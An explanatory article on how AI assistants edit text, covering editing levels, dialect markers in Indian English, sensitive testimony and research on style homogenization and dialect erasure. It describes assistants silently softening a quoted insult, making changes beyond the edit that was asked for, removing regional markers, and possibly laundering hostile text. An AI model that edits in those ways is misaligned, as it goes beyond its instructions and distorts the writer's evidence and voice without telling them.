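# How an AI assistant should preserve a writer's regional voice when editing sensitive text

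## What does it mean to edit a text and keep the writer's voice?

Editing means correcting and improving a text, usually one that somebody else wrote. Many people now ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot to do it. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace assistant M365 Copilot Chat, found that editing made up almost a quarter of all use. Typically the writer pastes in a draft, types "fix this" or "make this more professional", and gets a new version back in seconds.

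The new version should still sound like the person who wrote the draft. Voice means the features of wording, grammar, rhythm and stance by which readers recognise who is writing. Faithful editing makes the changes the writer asked for and leaves meaning, stance and voice otherwise intact. That takes more care when the writer uses a regional or ethnic variety of English, and more again when the subject is painful or the words are offensive. This letter, an invented example, has both difficulties:

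> Respected Sir, kindly do the needful in my matter. The floor manager called me 'dirty villager' infront of everyone. When I went to discuss about it, HR told me to forget it. I cried in the bathroom only. I will not forget it.

The letter has one plain error, "infront". It has five features of Indian English: "Respected Sir", "kindly", "do the needful", "discuss about" and "only" at the end of a sentence. It also quotes an insult, which is the evidence for the complaint.

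### Dialect, register and individual style

A variety, or dialect, is a form of a language shared by a region or community, with its own regular vocabulary, grammar and conventions. The writer of the letter might say "discuss about" to a colleague, a cousin or a judge. Register is the level of formality and the manner that suit a situation, and people shift it many times a day without changing dialect. "Respected Sir" suits a petition to a superior but would be too formal for a text message to a sister. Indian English has both formal and casual registers, so a writer who says "make this more formal" is not literally asking for the text to be more American.

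Individual style belongs to one person. In the letter, it shows in the short, flat sentences and in the ending, where the writer repeats HR's words about forgetting it to say that they will not. Such habits can reveal a good deal about a writer. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews a long line of research on inferring a writer's age, gender, personality and cultural affiliation from language alone.

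Dialect markers are features that point to a particular variety of a language. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) compiles 108 of them for Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English and sorts them into three types. Lexical markers involve vocabulary, such as "prepone" (move a meeting to an earlier time) and "do the needful" (do what is necessary). Syntactic markers involve grammar, such as "discuss about" where Standard American English has "discuss". Pragmatic markers, such as "Respected Sir" and "kindly", handle politeness and social position. In an Indian office letter, "kindly" expresses respect towards someone higher up, which "please" does not quite do.

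Final "only" appears in *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020), which develops methods for automatically detecting 22 features of Indian English. Its example is "I was there yesterday only", where "only" puts the focus on "yesterday". In the letter, "only" puts the focus on the bathroom and means roughly "right there in the bathroom". An American reader will probably take it to mean "in the bathroom and nowhere else" and may find the sentence clumsy.

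None of the five markers is an error, because each follows the conventions of the writer's own variety. An error breaks those conventions, as the misspelling "infront" does in both Delhi and Boston. "Discuss about" is regular among people who use it, and its grammar is not odd. English speakers everywhere say "talk about" and "a discussion about", and varieties differ over which verbs take the preposition. Navneet and colleagues argue similarly that "do the needful" is a productive construction of Indian English that expresses obligation within a hierarchy and needs no correcting. Schools teach the standard variety and formal readers expect it, which is a real advantage for a writer with a job application to send, but that advantage is social and doesn't make the standard variety's grammar better.

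The distinction is harder to apply to a single line of text. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) lists dropped articles as a feature of Indian English, based on linguistic research, but a missing "the" can also be a typing slip or a learner's mistake. Many of the 22 features in *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* occur in other dialects too, so one instance rarely identifies a variety. An editor has to look for other signs of the dialect in the rest of the text (a letter that opens "Respected Sir" makes the dialect reading more likely) or ask the writer.

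### How far an editor may go

Professional editors agree on a level of edit before they start. The table follows *Definitions of editorial skills* and the fuller *Professional Editorial Standards 2024*, both from Editors Canada, the Canadian editors' association. It leaves out structural editing, which reorganises whole documents.

| Level | What the editor may do | Where the editor stops |
|---|---|---|
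| Proofreading | Correct spelling slips, inconsistencies and formatting faults | Does no copy editing or restyling without permission |
| Copy editing | Correct grammar, spelling, punctuation and usage; make the text consistent; query doubtful facts | Does not recast sentences just to make them smoother |
| Line editing (also "stylistic editing") | Recast sentences and paragraphs for clarity and flow; cut wordiness, clichés and euphemisms | Changes only what needs it and keeps the author's voice and tone |
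| Rewriting | Write new material from the content the writer supplied | Has a free hand with wording, though the content comes from the writer |

In publishing, a proofreader checks pages after layout. Someone who asks an AI assistant to "proofread this" usually means a light check of a draft, and that is what the word means here.

Some duties apply at every level of editing short of rewriting. Editors Canada expects editors to stay within the agreed scope, keep voice, tone and register consistent, and preserve the intended meaning. It also expects them to show their edits through an agreed system, such as tracked changes, so that the writer can review them and object.

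Dialect is most at risk during copy editing. The standards have the copy editor correct faulty subject–verb agreement and incorrect idioms, which assumes a particular variety of English as the measure of correctness. African American English, a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak, regularly drops the "-s" in "she walks", and a copy editor working to Standard American English will put it back. The same standards offer a partial remedy in the style sheet, which records the choices an editor applies throughout a text. It may include vernacular usages as well as the choice of Canadian, British or American spelling. The editor of the letter would keep "discuss about" if the style sheet specifies Indian English and cut "about" if it specifies American English. If nobody has named a variety, the editor picks one by default, perhaps without noticing.

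AI assistants are in that last position most of the time. "Make this better" could refer to any row of the table. Editors Canada advises human editors to negotiate, since the level a client requests is sometimes not the level the text needs. An assistant can ask too, but often it has to guess. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, gives guidance for one such guess. A user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would interpret the request too liberally. The document also says Claude should respect preferences that users would not think to state, such as a programmer's expectation that corrected code will come back in the same programming language. The same reasoning seems to cover a writer who expects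 a corrected letter to come back in the same English.

### One letter, two edits

Suppose the writer of the letter asks an assistant to correct it. The left column below shows a proofread version, and the right column shows the kind of smooth rewrite that a request to "make this professional" can produce.

| Proofread | Smooth rewrite |
|---|---|
| Respected Sir, kindly do the needful in my matter. | Hello, please take the necessary action on my case. |
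| The floor manager called me 'dirty villager' **in front** of everyone. | The floor manager made an inappropriate remark to me in front of colleagues. |
| When I went to discuss about it, HR told me to forget it. | When I went to discuss it, HR advised me to move on. |
| I cried in the bathroom only. | I found this very upsetting. |
| I will not forget it. | The incident has stayed with me. |

The proofread changes one word, while the rewrite removes all five markers. Navneet and colleagues recorded language models making similar changes to four of them, turning "Respected Sir" into "Hello", "kindly" into "please", "do the needful" into "take necessary action" and "discuss about" into "discuss". The loss of "only" and all the rewrite's changes to the insult and the distress are invented to show what can go wrong.

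Those invented losses matter more to the complaint than the markers do. An investigator can ask witnesses whether the manager said "dirty villager", but nobody can confirm or deny "an inappropriate remark", which also hides the manager's contempt for someone from the countryside. "HR advised me to move on" makes HR's dismissive response sound like counselling. In the original last line the writer refuses to drop the matter, but in the edited version they only report a lingering hurt. Someone who read only the right-hand column would see a polite, competent letter about something fairly minor.

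A writer could reasonably want some of these changes. If the letter is going to a head office in Chicago, "please take the necessary action" may get a quicker answer, and a writer who asks for Standard American English should have it. That request covers the regional markers but not the insult, which is as easy to quote in American English as in Indian English. Scoring the two edits is a separate problem, and it is tricky because the rewrite keeps the gist.

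### Four kinds of sensitive text

Sensitive text describes trauma or intimate matters, or contains slurs, profanity, hostility or contested claims, whether or not it is harmful. It helps to distinguish four kinds, because an edit that improves one kind can damage another.

Testimony of harm is an account of something bad that happened, usually to the writer. Examples include a workplace complaint, a statement to the police and a memoir of an abusive marriage. Its details are evidence, and its tone often is too. The main danger when editing it is silent softening, which means making offensive, angry or painful content milder without being asked and without telling the writer.

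Writers can quote or reclaim offensive words without attacking anyone. The writer of the complaint letter quotes the manager's insult, "dirty villager", to report it. A novelist gives a slur to a bigoted character. Many gay and lesbian people have reclaimed "queer", a word used to insult them, and call themselves by it. A check for offensive vocabulary cannot distinguish these uses from abuse, because the words are the same in both.

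Some texts make strong political or religious claims, such as a leaflet that calls a government criminal or a sermon that promises damnation. Many readers will object, and the writer usually knows this. An editor can ask for a source or point out a factual mistake, but adding a balancing sentence or changing "criminal" to "controversial" changes the opinion the writer expressed.

Careful editing can do harm when a text is hostile to others, such as a threat, a harassing message or a post urging neighbours to drive a family out. Better grammar and a calmer tone may make the message more persuasive or help it get past a moderator. Laundering is editing that makes harmful text more acceptable, credible or effective while its harmful aim remains. An assistant that never softens a text avoids weakening what the writer meant but can still launder harmful text, so any rule for editing has to address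 both dangers.

The kinds of sensitive text overlap. The letter is testimony that also quotes an offensive word. "I will not forget it" follows HR's "forget it", so it reads more plainly as a refusal to be silenced, but a nervous reader might take it as a threat.

Editors Canada's professional standards help with part of this. They ask stylistic editors to point out potentially harmful wording, suggest alternatives and understand the author's intentions. A more general passage allows editors to flag, amend or remove offensive material, so the standards do not forbid softening outright. They are stricter about quotations. A copy editor who finds a spelling or grammar error in a quotation should ask whether it was in the original. It would be strange to ask before correcting a misspelling in a quoted insult but replace the whole insult without asking. Replacing it with "an inappropriate remark"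 would also add a euphemism, which line editors are supposed to remove.

### How an assistant is made

An assistant begins as a language model, a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. In pretraining, developers train it on an enormous body of text. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists public web material, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to do what people ask, using example requests with good answers. *Instella* (2025) reports using 2.3 million such pairs for a small open model. Preference training then moves the model towards answers that people, or a model standing in for them, rate more highly. In the standard version, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the model writes several answers to one request and people rank them. Developers train a reward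 model to predict those rankings, then adjust the assistant towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A simpler method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and learns from the comparisons themselves (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026).

Safety training can use the same techniques on dangerous requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) has the model answer each harmful prompt several times. When the answers include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, training favours the refusal. The recipe also adds short, harmless requests that begin with words like "Write" or "Explain", and keeps sensitive wording in them where it sounds natural. Without these additions, the safety data would pair almost all short task requests with refusals. "Correct this letter" is a similar harmless request, even when the letter contains the words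 "dirty villager".

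## How much do AI assistants change a writer's style when they edit?

AI assistants usually change a draft's style noticeably when asked to "please improve this", but they preserve most of the style when asked to fix only the grammar. Researchers have measured both cases, mainly by having models edit texts that people had already written and counting what changed.

### What happens to a personal story

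*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) is the closest study of recent commercial models. It uses 300 first-person accounts of real experiences, averaging 244 words and including Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of oral histories. In March 2026, van Nuenen gave every story to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro under three instructions, which produced 2,700 rewrites. The basic instruction was "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning."

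Each rewrite was then compared with its original on 13 countable features of style. Under the basic instruction, each feature moved in the same direction in all three models. The table shows eight of the features, averaged over the models. Function words are the small grammatical words, such as "the", "of" and "but".

| Feature | Average change | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% | +1.59 |
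| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Commas | +67% | +1.40 |
| Function words | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Dashes | +326% | +1.12 |
| Emotion words | +14% | +0.58 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31% | −0.48 |

The last column gives Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size. It divides the average change by a standard deviation, which measures spread, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Percentages alone can mislead here. Word length rose by only 8.5%, but average word length differs so little from one story to the next that this is a big move. Contractions fell by 31%, but the fall was so uneven across stories that d comes out just under medium. (For contractions, pronouns and emotion words, the study divides by the spread of the changes, and for the other features by the spread of the scores.)

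The effect, averaged over all 13 features and ignoring direction, was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The mean across the three models was 1.11, a large effect. The result across all 13 features is a little less impressive than it sounds, because van Nuenen chose them from earlier research on style and other features might have behaved differently.

For example, in a post about a break-up, GPT-5.4 changed the writer's last line from "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying". It also corrected the spelling and split a long, breathless run of clauses into separate sentences. The edit kept all the facts but made the writer sound calmer.

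The rewrites also contained less narration of events and more reflection on them. Clauses with verbs of action or perception, such as "I walked" or "I saw", became less common (d = −0.31), while phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back" and "I now realize", became more common (+0.49). Words like "because" declined (−0.47) and abstract nouns increased (+0.58). These effects are smaller than those for vocabulary, but they matter more for testimony. In the complaint letter, "I cried in the bathroom only" reports an event in a place, whereas "The incident has stayed with me", from the invented smooth rewrite, uses an abstract noun and has a narrator looking back on the event.

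The amount of change also depended on the story's source. Contractions fell steeply in the transcripts of speech (d = −1.15), less in Reddit posts (−0.53) and hardly at all in the written recollections (−0.11), which were already fairly formal. GPT-5.4 added a few contractions to the recollections. This looks more like a pull towards a middling style from both sides than a simple preference for formality.

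### Do different writers end up sounding alike?

Homogenization means that different writers' texts move towards one common style, so to find it researchers have to check whether the differences between writers shrink. An editor who made every text slightly more formal would leave those differences as they were.

In van Nuenen's stories, AI rewriting narrowed the spread between texts on 78% of 58 style features for Claude, 74% for Gemini and 60% for GPT-5.4. A second test used patterns of letters and word length to search the 300 originals for the one closest in style to each rewrite. It found the right original for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected from guessing. A human reader would probably do much better by going on the content, since the rewrites stayed close to their originals in meaning. The stories are short for this kind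 of matching, though. There was also no comparison with versions edited by people, so it is hard to say how much of the loss a human editor would also have caused.

The rewrites have a more varied vocabulary than the originals but are also more alike, because the new words tend to be ones a language model would predict. When van Nuenen measured how predictable the texts were to GPT-2, an older model, the rewrites from all three assistants were more predictable than the originals. GPT-5.4's were the most predictable, although it changed the 13 features least, so which assistant changes a writer's style least depends partly on the measure.

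*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026, covers a much larger body of text, with older models. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), led with an analysis of more than 880,000 texts. About 778,000 of those come from an observational part of the research that tracked real-world writing over time. The best-known result, a 21 to 50% fall in the variance of writing complexity, comes from a separate and much smaller experiment.

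In the experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT. They scored each text for complexity, using measures such as how many different words it contains and how far apart grammatically linked words are. If the variance (spread) of these scores falls, simple and complex writers' texts have become more alike in complexity. Llama 3's rephrasing of the Reddit stories roughly halved the variance. Gemini Pro's rephrasing of the same stories produced a smaller drop that could be due to chance. When Llama 3 revised the abstracts for grammar, the variance rose by about 23%, just short of significance on the main test.

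The observational part covers Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts from 2018 onwards. Variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The estimated share of AI-written text helped predict later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because the abstracts were already growing more alike before ChatGPT, and the Reddit result depends on a 20-month lag in data that include only two years of ChatGPT. The pattern is consistent with assistants making published writing more uniform, but other causes could produce it.

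Sourati and colleagues also tested whether rewriting hides authors' traits, such as gender and age. They trained classifiers to guess these traits from the original texts, then ran them on the rewritten versions. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 on average. For gender, it fell from 0.69 to 0.62. For the age group of members of the US Congress, it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 expected from guessing. After rewriting, the classifiers also more often mistook authors for older people, men and Democrats.

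*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) raises a fair objection to this test. The classifiers were trained only on original texts, so they may have failed because rewritten text was unfamiliar. If so, a classifier trained on some rewritten text could still detect the traits. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that the clues the classifiers relied on weakened, but not how much information about the writer is unrecoverable.

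The age of the models is a bigger limitation. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, Gemini Pro from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024. Van Nuenen's results are a better guide to commercial assistants in 2026, and they support the same conclusion.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. The researchers had three large open models, which anyone can download, edit 1,000 human documents under 31 different prompts, which gave 273,420 edited texts for analysis. On 14 features of style, the edited texts stayed closer to their human originals than to text that AI had written from scratch. A classifier using those features scored 0.98 at separating edited from AI-written text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but 0.80 at separating edited from untouched human text. Variety of vocabulary, which rose sharply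 in van Nuenen's stories, barely rose here (d = +0.24).

AI editing changes a text without simply turning it into AI prose. A detector that read the full text instead of the 14 features could tell edited from human writing with a score of 0.97. But the results of Shan and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that all AI editing pushes style in one direction. In their texts, the share of content words fell sharply and the share of function words rose, whereas van Nuenen found that function words declined. The two studies used different models, prompts and genres, any of which could explain the difference. There is good evidence that commercial assistants pull personal stories towards a common style when rewriting them, but it is less certain that this happens in other cases.

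### Does "improve" simply invite changes?

An obvious objection is that people who ask for an improved text are asking for a different one, since they could have asked for only the errors to be fixed. Several of the experiments are relevant to this objection, though not all of them test what they seem to.

One of van Nuenen's three instructions left out the word "improve" and read "Please rewrite the following story." Its average effect was 1.16, slightly higher than the 1.11 for "improve", and every feature moved in the same direction under both instructions, so the word "improve" does not explain the changes. But "rewrite" doesn't ask for restraint, and a model that changes a lot in response is following the instruction.

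The same problem affects the most striking figures in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021 and revised by hand after receiving notes from an expert. For comparison with the students' revisions, the researchers had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same first drafts. Under a prompt the researchers call "minimal", the models used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns. Word choice moved about twice as far from the first draft as it did in the students' own revisions.

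According to the paper's appendix, the "minimal" prompt read "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." It limits only the length, so the result is less alarming than it would be if the prompt had asked for minimal edits. With Claude Haiku, this prompt changed the vocabulary more than the general prompt, which just said to revise the essay. The figures are good evidence of what happens when someone asks for a rewrite of the same length, but weak evidence about light editing.

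The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", comes closer. To measure changes in meaning, Abdulhai and colleagues used a program that turns each essay into a list of numbers, so that essays with similar meanings get similar lists, and then measured the distance between draft and revision. Without the expert's notes, the distances under the two prompts were:

| Model | "Revise this essay for grammar" | "Minimal" (rewrite at similar length) |
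|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.039 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.051 | 0.240 |

The grammar request moved the essays a ninth to a fifth as far. With a second program of the same kind, adding the expert's notes to the grammar request moved the essays roughly three times as far as the grammar request alone. This is not very surprising, because the notes also discussed claims, evidence and reasoning, which conflicted with a request about grammar.

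Small average distances can still hide serious mistakes. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit said that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The edit dropped the student's "perhaps" and made the reason contradict the conclusion, but these changes would barely affect a distance score.

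In the cleanest test of models' replies, Chen and Chen gave small open models short messages, mostly tweets, online comments and requests, with four different editing instructions. The strictest was to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation. The table gives the share of the original tokens that the models changed or removed.

| Request | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
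| Fix only the grammar, spelling and punctuation | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| Polish, keeping the meaning | 10% | 13% | 36% |
| Polish, keeping the exact tone | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| Make it sound more professional | 29% | 39% | 63% |

The reply is mostly right about how much the models change. All three could leave a text nearly unchanged when the instruction was strict, and they made much heavier changes when the instruction said "professional" than when it said "polish". A writer who wants a proofread can get something close to one by asking for it explicitly.

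It is a less convincing defence of how models handle ordinary requests such as "Polish this message". Given that request, one model changed 10% of the text and another changed 36%. For comparison, translating the messages into German and back with a separate program changed 21%. The user has no way of knowing whether their model will edit lightly or heavily. Vague requests are common, and Sourati and colleagues used one in their own experiment. Their grammar prompt also invited "other revisions that are necessary", which leaves the model to decide how much to change.

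### Asking the assistant to keep the voice

Van Nuenen's third instruction asked the models to improve the story "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone". The average effect fell by about a third, from 1.11 to 0.76. It fell to 0.37 for GPT-5.4, between a small and a medium effect, but stayed above 0.9 for the other two models.

The remaining changes mostly went in the same direction as under the basic instruction. This was true of 85% of the features when each model was compared with itself. The exceptions were contractions and sentence length. GPT-5.4 and Claude had been removing contractions and lengthening sentences, but now they added a few contractions and shortened sentences, which looks like overcorrection.

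The instruction to keep the writer's voice reduced some changes more than others. The increases in emotion words and word length shrank by about 55%, but the losses of first-person pronouns and function words shrank by only 10 to 15%. Van Nuenen suggests that such an instruction limits a model's additions more than its deletions. Contractions do not fit that pattern well, since their average loss almost disappeared. The shift from recounting events to looking back on them was only partly reversed. Action and perception verbs returned almost to their original levels, but phrases like "looking back" remained more common than in the originals (d = +0.33, down from +0.49).

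When the prompt asked for the writer's voice, Claude's edits made the stories more alike than when it simply asked for improvement. The spread between texts narrowed on 95% of the 58 features, compared with 78% under the plain request. The other two models showed little or no such effect. One example suggests a possible reason. A writer described messaging a stranger online whose display name had changed to "disgusting trash". Claude's version added "Something inside me shifted" and a passage about a deep, almost instinctive need to see other people doing okay. Claude seems to have taken "voice" to mean an expressive literary manner and added one. If it gives several writers the same manner, each text becomes more expressive but the group becomes more uniform. This explanation is a guess, because van Nuenen's data show the pattern but not its cause.

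Chen and Chen gave a more exact list of what to keep, including how angry, polite, sarcastic or distressed the message sounded. Both Qwen models then changed just 2% of the text, less than half of what they changed when simply asked to polish. Llama changed 37%, about the same as before, though it preserved more of the tone. The Qwen models seem to have followed the instruction by hardly editing at all. That may be a good result for a writer with a sensitive text, but it means the instruction limited how much they edited, and there is little sign that the models had learned to improve a text while keeping its voice.

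Asking an assistant to keep the writer's voice is still worthwhile, since the request is short and helps on average. Limiting what the assistant may change is safer, because an instruction such as "fix only the spelling and punctuation" depends less on how the model interprets "voice".

### Do writers notice?

AI assistants do change a writer's style, at least when they write much of the text. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 27 relied on it heavily. Compared with the people who wrote without AI, these heavy users rated their essays as much less in their own voice and somewhat less creative, but were about equally satisfied with the result.

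Heavy users' essays were also less likely to take a side. An AI judge sorted the essays, and the share it classed as neutral was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people writing alone. This is a relative increase, so a share of 20%, for example, would rise to about 34%. The 28 people who used the assistant not at all or only lightly, such as to look things up or get advice, wrote essays much like those of the group without it.

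These comparisons are weaker evidence than fully randomized ones because the experiment randomly assigned access to the assistant, but participants chose how much to use it. Those who had the assistant do most of the writing may have had milder opinions about money or less interest in the task, so their essays might have been more neutral anyway. The experiment also tested writing with AI from the start, when there is no finished draft to preserve, so it cannot show that editing makes opinions milder.

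People said that the essay did not sound like them, but they were satisfied with it. With only 27 heavy users, the study could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction, but the gap in voice was large enough to show clearly. A company that judges its assistant by user satisfaction could easily miss a loss of voice that the same users would report if asked.

### Newer models and regional dialect

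The newest models in the five studies are the three that van Nuenen used in March 2026. Shan and colleagues published in August and Chen and Chen in November, but both teams used older open models for the editing. None of the studies tests an assistant released since the middle of 2026. Assuming that newer assistants edit more lightly or more heavily would be risky, because the average effect for Gemini 3.1 Pro was more than twice that for GPT-5.4.

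None of the five studies isolates regional dialect, either. Van Nuenen's oral histories may well contain regional speech, but the 13 features do not distinguish it, and the paper leaves dialect to future work. The 100 people in the essay experiment were all native English speakers living in the United States. Sourati and colleagues tried to detect traits including age, gender, party and personality, but not region or ethnicity. A fall in contractions or a rise in commas shows that style changed, but an edit to a text in Indian English could make both changes and keep every dialect marker, or make neither and remove them all.

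This gap matters most for the grammar-only request, which did so well in these tests. An assistant that corrects to Standard American English will treat "discuss about" as one of the errors it was asked to fix. Deleting "about" and the final "only" from the 43-word complaint letter would change less than 5% of its words, which is within the range that Chen and Chen recorded for their strictest instruction. By their measure this would be a very light edit, but it would remove both of the letter's grammatical markers of Indian English.

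## What happens to regional and ethnic varieties of English?

AI assistants often remove dialect markers, especially politeness formulas, when asked to make a text more professional. The direct evidence comes mainly from one study of small open models. Experiments with British academics, Indian writers and African American tweets also support this, though most of them test something other than editing.

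### Counting markers before and after an edit

Navneet and colleagues collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles: 601 in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean English, 89 in Nigerian English and 539 in American English for comparison. Five open models, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough guide to its size), edited every text under three prompts:

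- "Make this text more professional & grammatically correct" (the baseline)
- "Improve the clarity & grammar of this text" (neutral)
- "Improve clarity & grammar while preserving cultural voice & regional expressions" (preservation)

A program then looked for the study's 108 markers in each original and each edited version. The Identity Erasure Rate (IER) is the share of a text's markers that are missing after editing:

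IER = (markers in the original − markers in the edited version) ÷ markers in the original

The paper's example is an email containing "Kindly do the needful & revert back", which has three markers ("revert back" means "reply"). If the edited email keeps only "revert back", it has lost two of the three markers and the IER is 0.67.

A second measure, the Semantic Preservation Score (SPS), checks whether the meaning survived. Like the student essay study, it represents each text as a list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists. A score near 1 means the texts have nearly the same meaning, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

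Under the baseline prompt, the five models together erased just over half of the markers:

| Type of marker | Examples | Occurrences in the originals | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | "Respected Sir", "kindly" | 198 | 71.5% |
| Syntactic | "discuss about" | 166 | 56.3% |
| Lexical | "do the needful", "prepone" | 260 | 37.1% |
| All | | 624 | 53.1% |

Navneet and colleagues had predicted that pragmatic markers would be lost most often. "Kindly send the file" and "Please send the file" ask for the same thing, so an editor who looks only at the information has no reason to keep "kindly". "Prepone" is harder to lose by accident because the sentence needs some word for moving the meeting. The similarity score is also insensitive to the loss of markers. In the paper's analysis, SPS falls only from 0.748 to 0.730 as IER rises from 0 to 20%, so a developer who checked edits for meaning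 alone would hardly notice that the markers had gone.

### Problems with the averages

The paper's abstract gives a much lower overall IER of 10.26%. Part of the gap exists because that figure covers all three prompts, while 53.1% covers only the baseline. But even for the baseline alone, the average IER is only 11.56%.

The likeliest explanation is that texts with no markers got into the average. By the paper's definition, IER is undefined for such texts and the calculation leaves them out. Yet the sample sizes given with the averages are 1,490 texts per model, which is the whole collection, American English included. The collection has only 624 marker occurrences, so at least 866 of the texts contain none, although the paper describes selecting texts that had at least one. Counting those texts as zeros would drag the average down by about the right amount. If 22% of the texts had markers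 and lost 53% of them, the average would come out at 11.7%. For a writer whose text does contain dialect markers, 53.1% is therefore the more useful number. (A smaller mismatch remains. The five models' baseline scores average 12.2%, which should equal the 11.56% reported for the same edits.)

The preservation prompt reduced the average from 11.56% to 8.21%, a drop of 29%. The zeros don't affect this percentage, because they shrink both averages in the same proportion. But if the rate per marker also fell by 29%, the models would still erase about 38% of markers when explicitly asked to preserve regional expressions. Much of the improvement also had little to do with that request. The neutral prompt, which omits the word "professional" and never mentions voice or region, cut erasure by 19%. Adding the request to preserve cultural voice cut it by a further 12%.

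Across the five models, those that lost fewer markers also kept less of the original meaning. Mistral-7B had the highest IER (20.5%) and the highest similarity score (0.857), Qwen3-8B had the lowest of both (3.5% and 0.589), and the other three fell in the same order. The paper concludes that preserving markers does not cause any loss of meaning. Its comparison of prompts supports this, since similarity rose slightly under the preservation prompt, but its comparison of models does not. Qwen3-8B may have repeated the original sentences and then added commentary, which would keep every marker but lower the similarity score. This is a guess, but the model's low IER is a poor reason to choose it as an editor.

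Navneet and colleagues also describe "false preservation", in which an edit keeps a word but strips its social force. For example, if the sentences around "kindly" become brisk and casual, the word can read as ordinary politeness rather than deference. For Mistral-7B, false preservation rose from 8% under the baseline prompt to 23% under the preservation prompt. IER counts these words as saved, so the 29% improvement probably includes some words that lost their social force.

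The idea is valuable, but the evidence for it is weak. No speakers of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English judged the edited texts, and only someone who uses "kindly" to show deference can tell whether it still sounds deferential. The researchers relied instead on pattern matching and a language model's judgments, and they acknowledge that neither can replace speakers.

### Drift towards American English

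British English is a useful test because it is also a standard variety, with its own dictionaries and high prestige. If assistants merely preferred correct, formal English, they would have no reason to change it.

Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to predict researchers' language backgrounds from the abstracts of their papers, using eight labels that included American and British English. GPT-4o then rewrote the abstracts under three prompts, ranging from light proofreading to a full improvement of fluency. Of 50 British abstracts from 2015 or earlier, one classifier labelled 28 correctly before the rewriting and only about 6 afterwards, averaged over the prompts. It labelled slightly more of the American abstracts correctly after the rewriting, but it also labelled many others American. The share of abstracts labelled American that had American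 authors fell from 60% to 34%.

The averages don't show how much of this effect came from light proofreading. The researchers also inferred each author's background from names and university affiliations, and some of those inferences will be wrong. They trained the classifiers on unedited abstracts, so Chen and Chen's objection applies here too: the rewritten text may have been too different from the training data. That would explain a general loss of accuracy, but it explains less well why so many of the misclassified abstracts were labeled American English.

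This trend predates AI assistants. On published abstracts that the researchers had not altered, the same classifier was 73% accurate for those published up to 2015, 65% for those from 2016 to 2022 and 63% for those from 2023 to 2025. Only the first fall is statistically significant. Utami and Sasano suggest neural machine translation, which became widely available around 2016, as an explanation.

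*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) supports the result with 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms. Under neutral prompts, models mostly produced the American form. Asking for British English shifted them towards British forms but did not consistently remove the American default.

The evidence on Indian writers comes from a study of autocomplete, which suggests the next few words as a person types. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote short essays about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, as well as an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some people in each group, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o.

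With AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and a classifier's accuracy in telling the two groups apart fell from 90.6% to 83.5%. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%; always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55% on the emails written with AI. The emails matter most here because they are workplace letters to a superior and mention few Indian foods or festivals that could reveal the writer's background.

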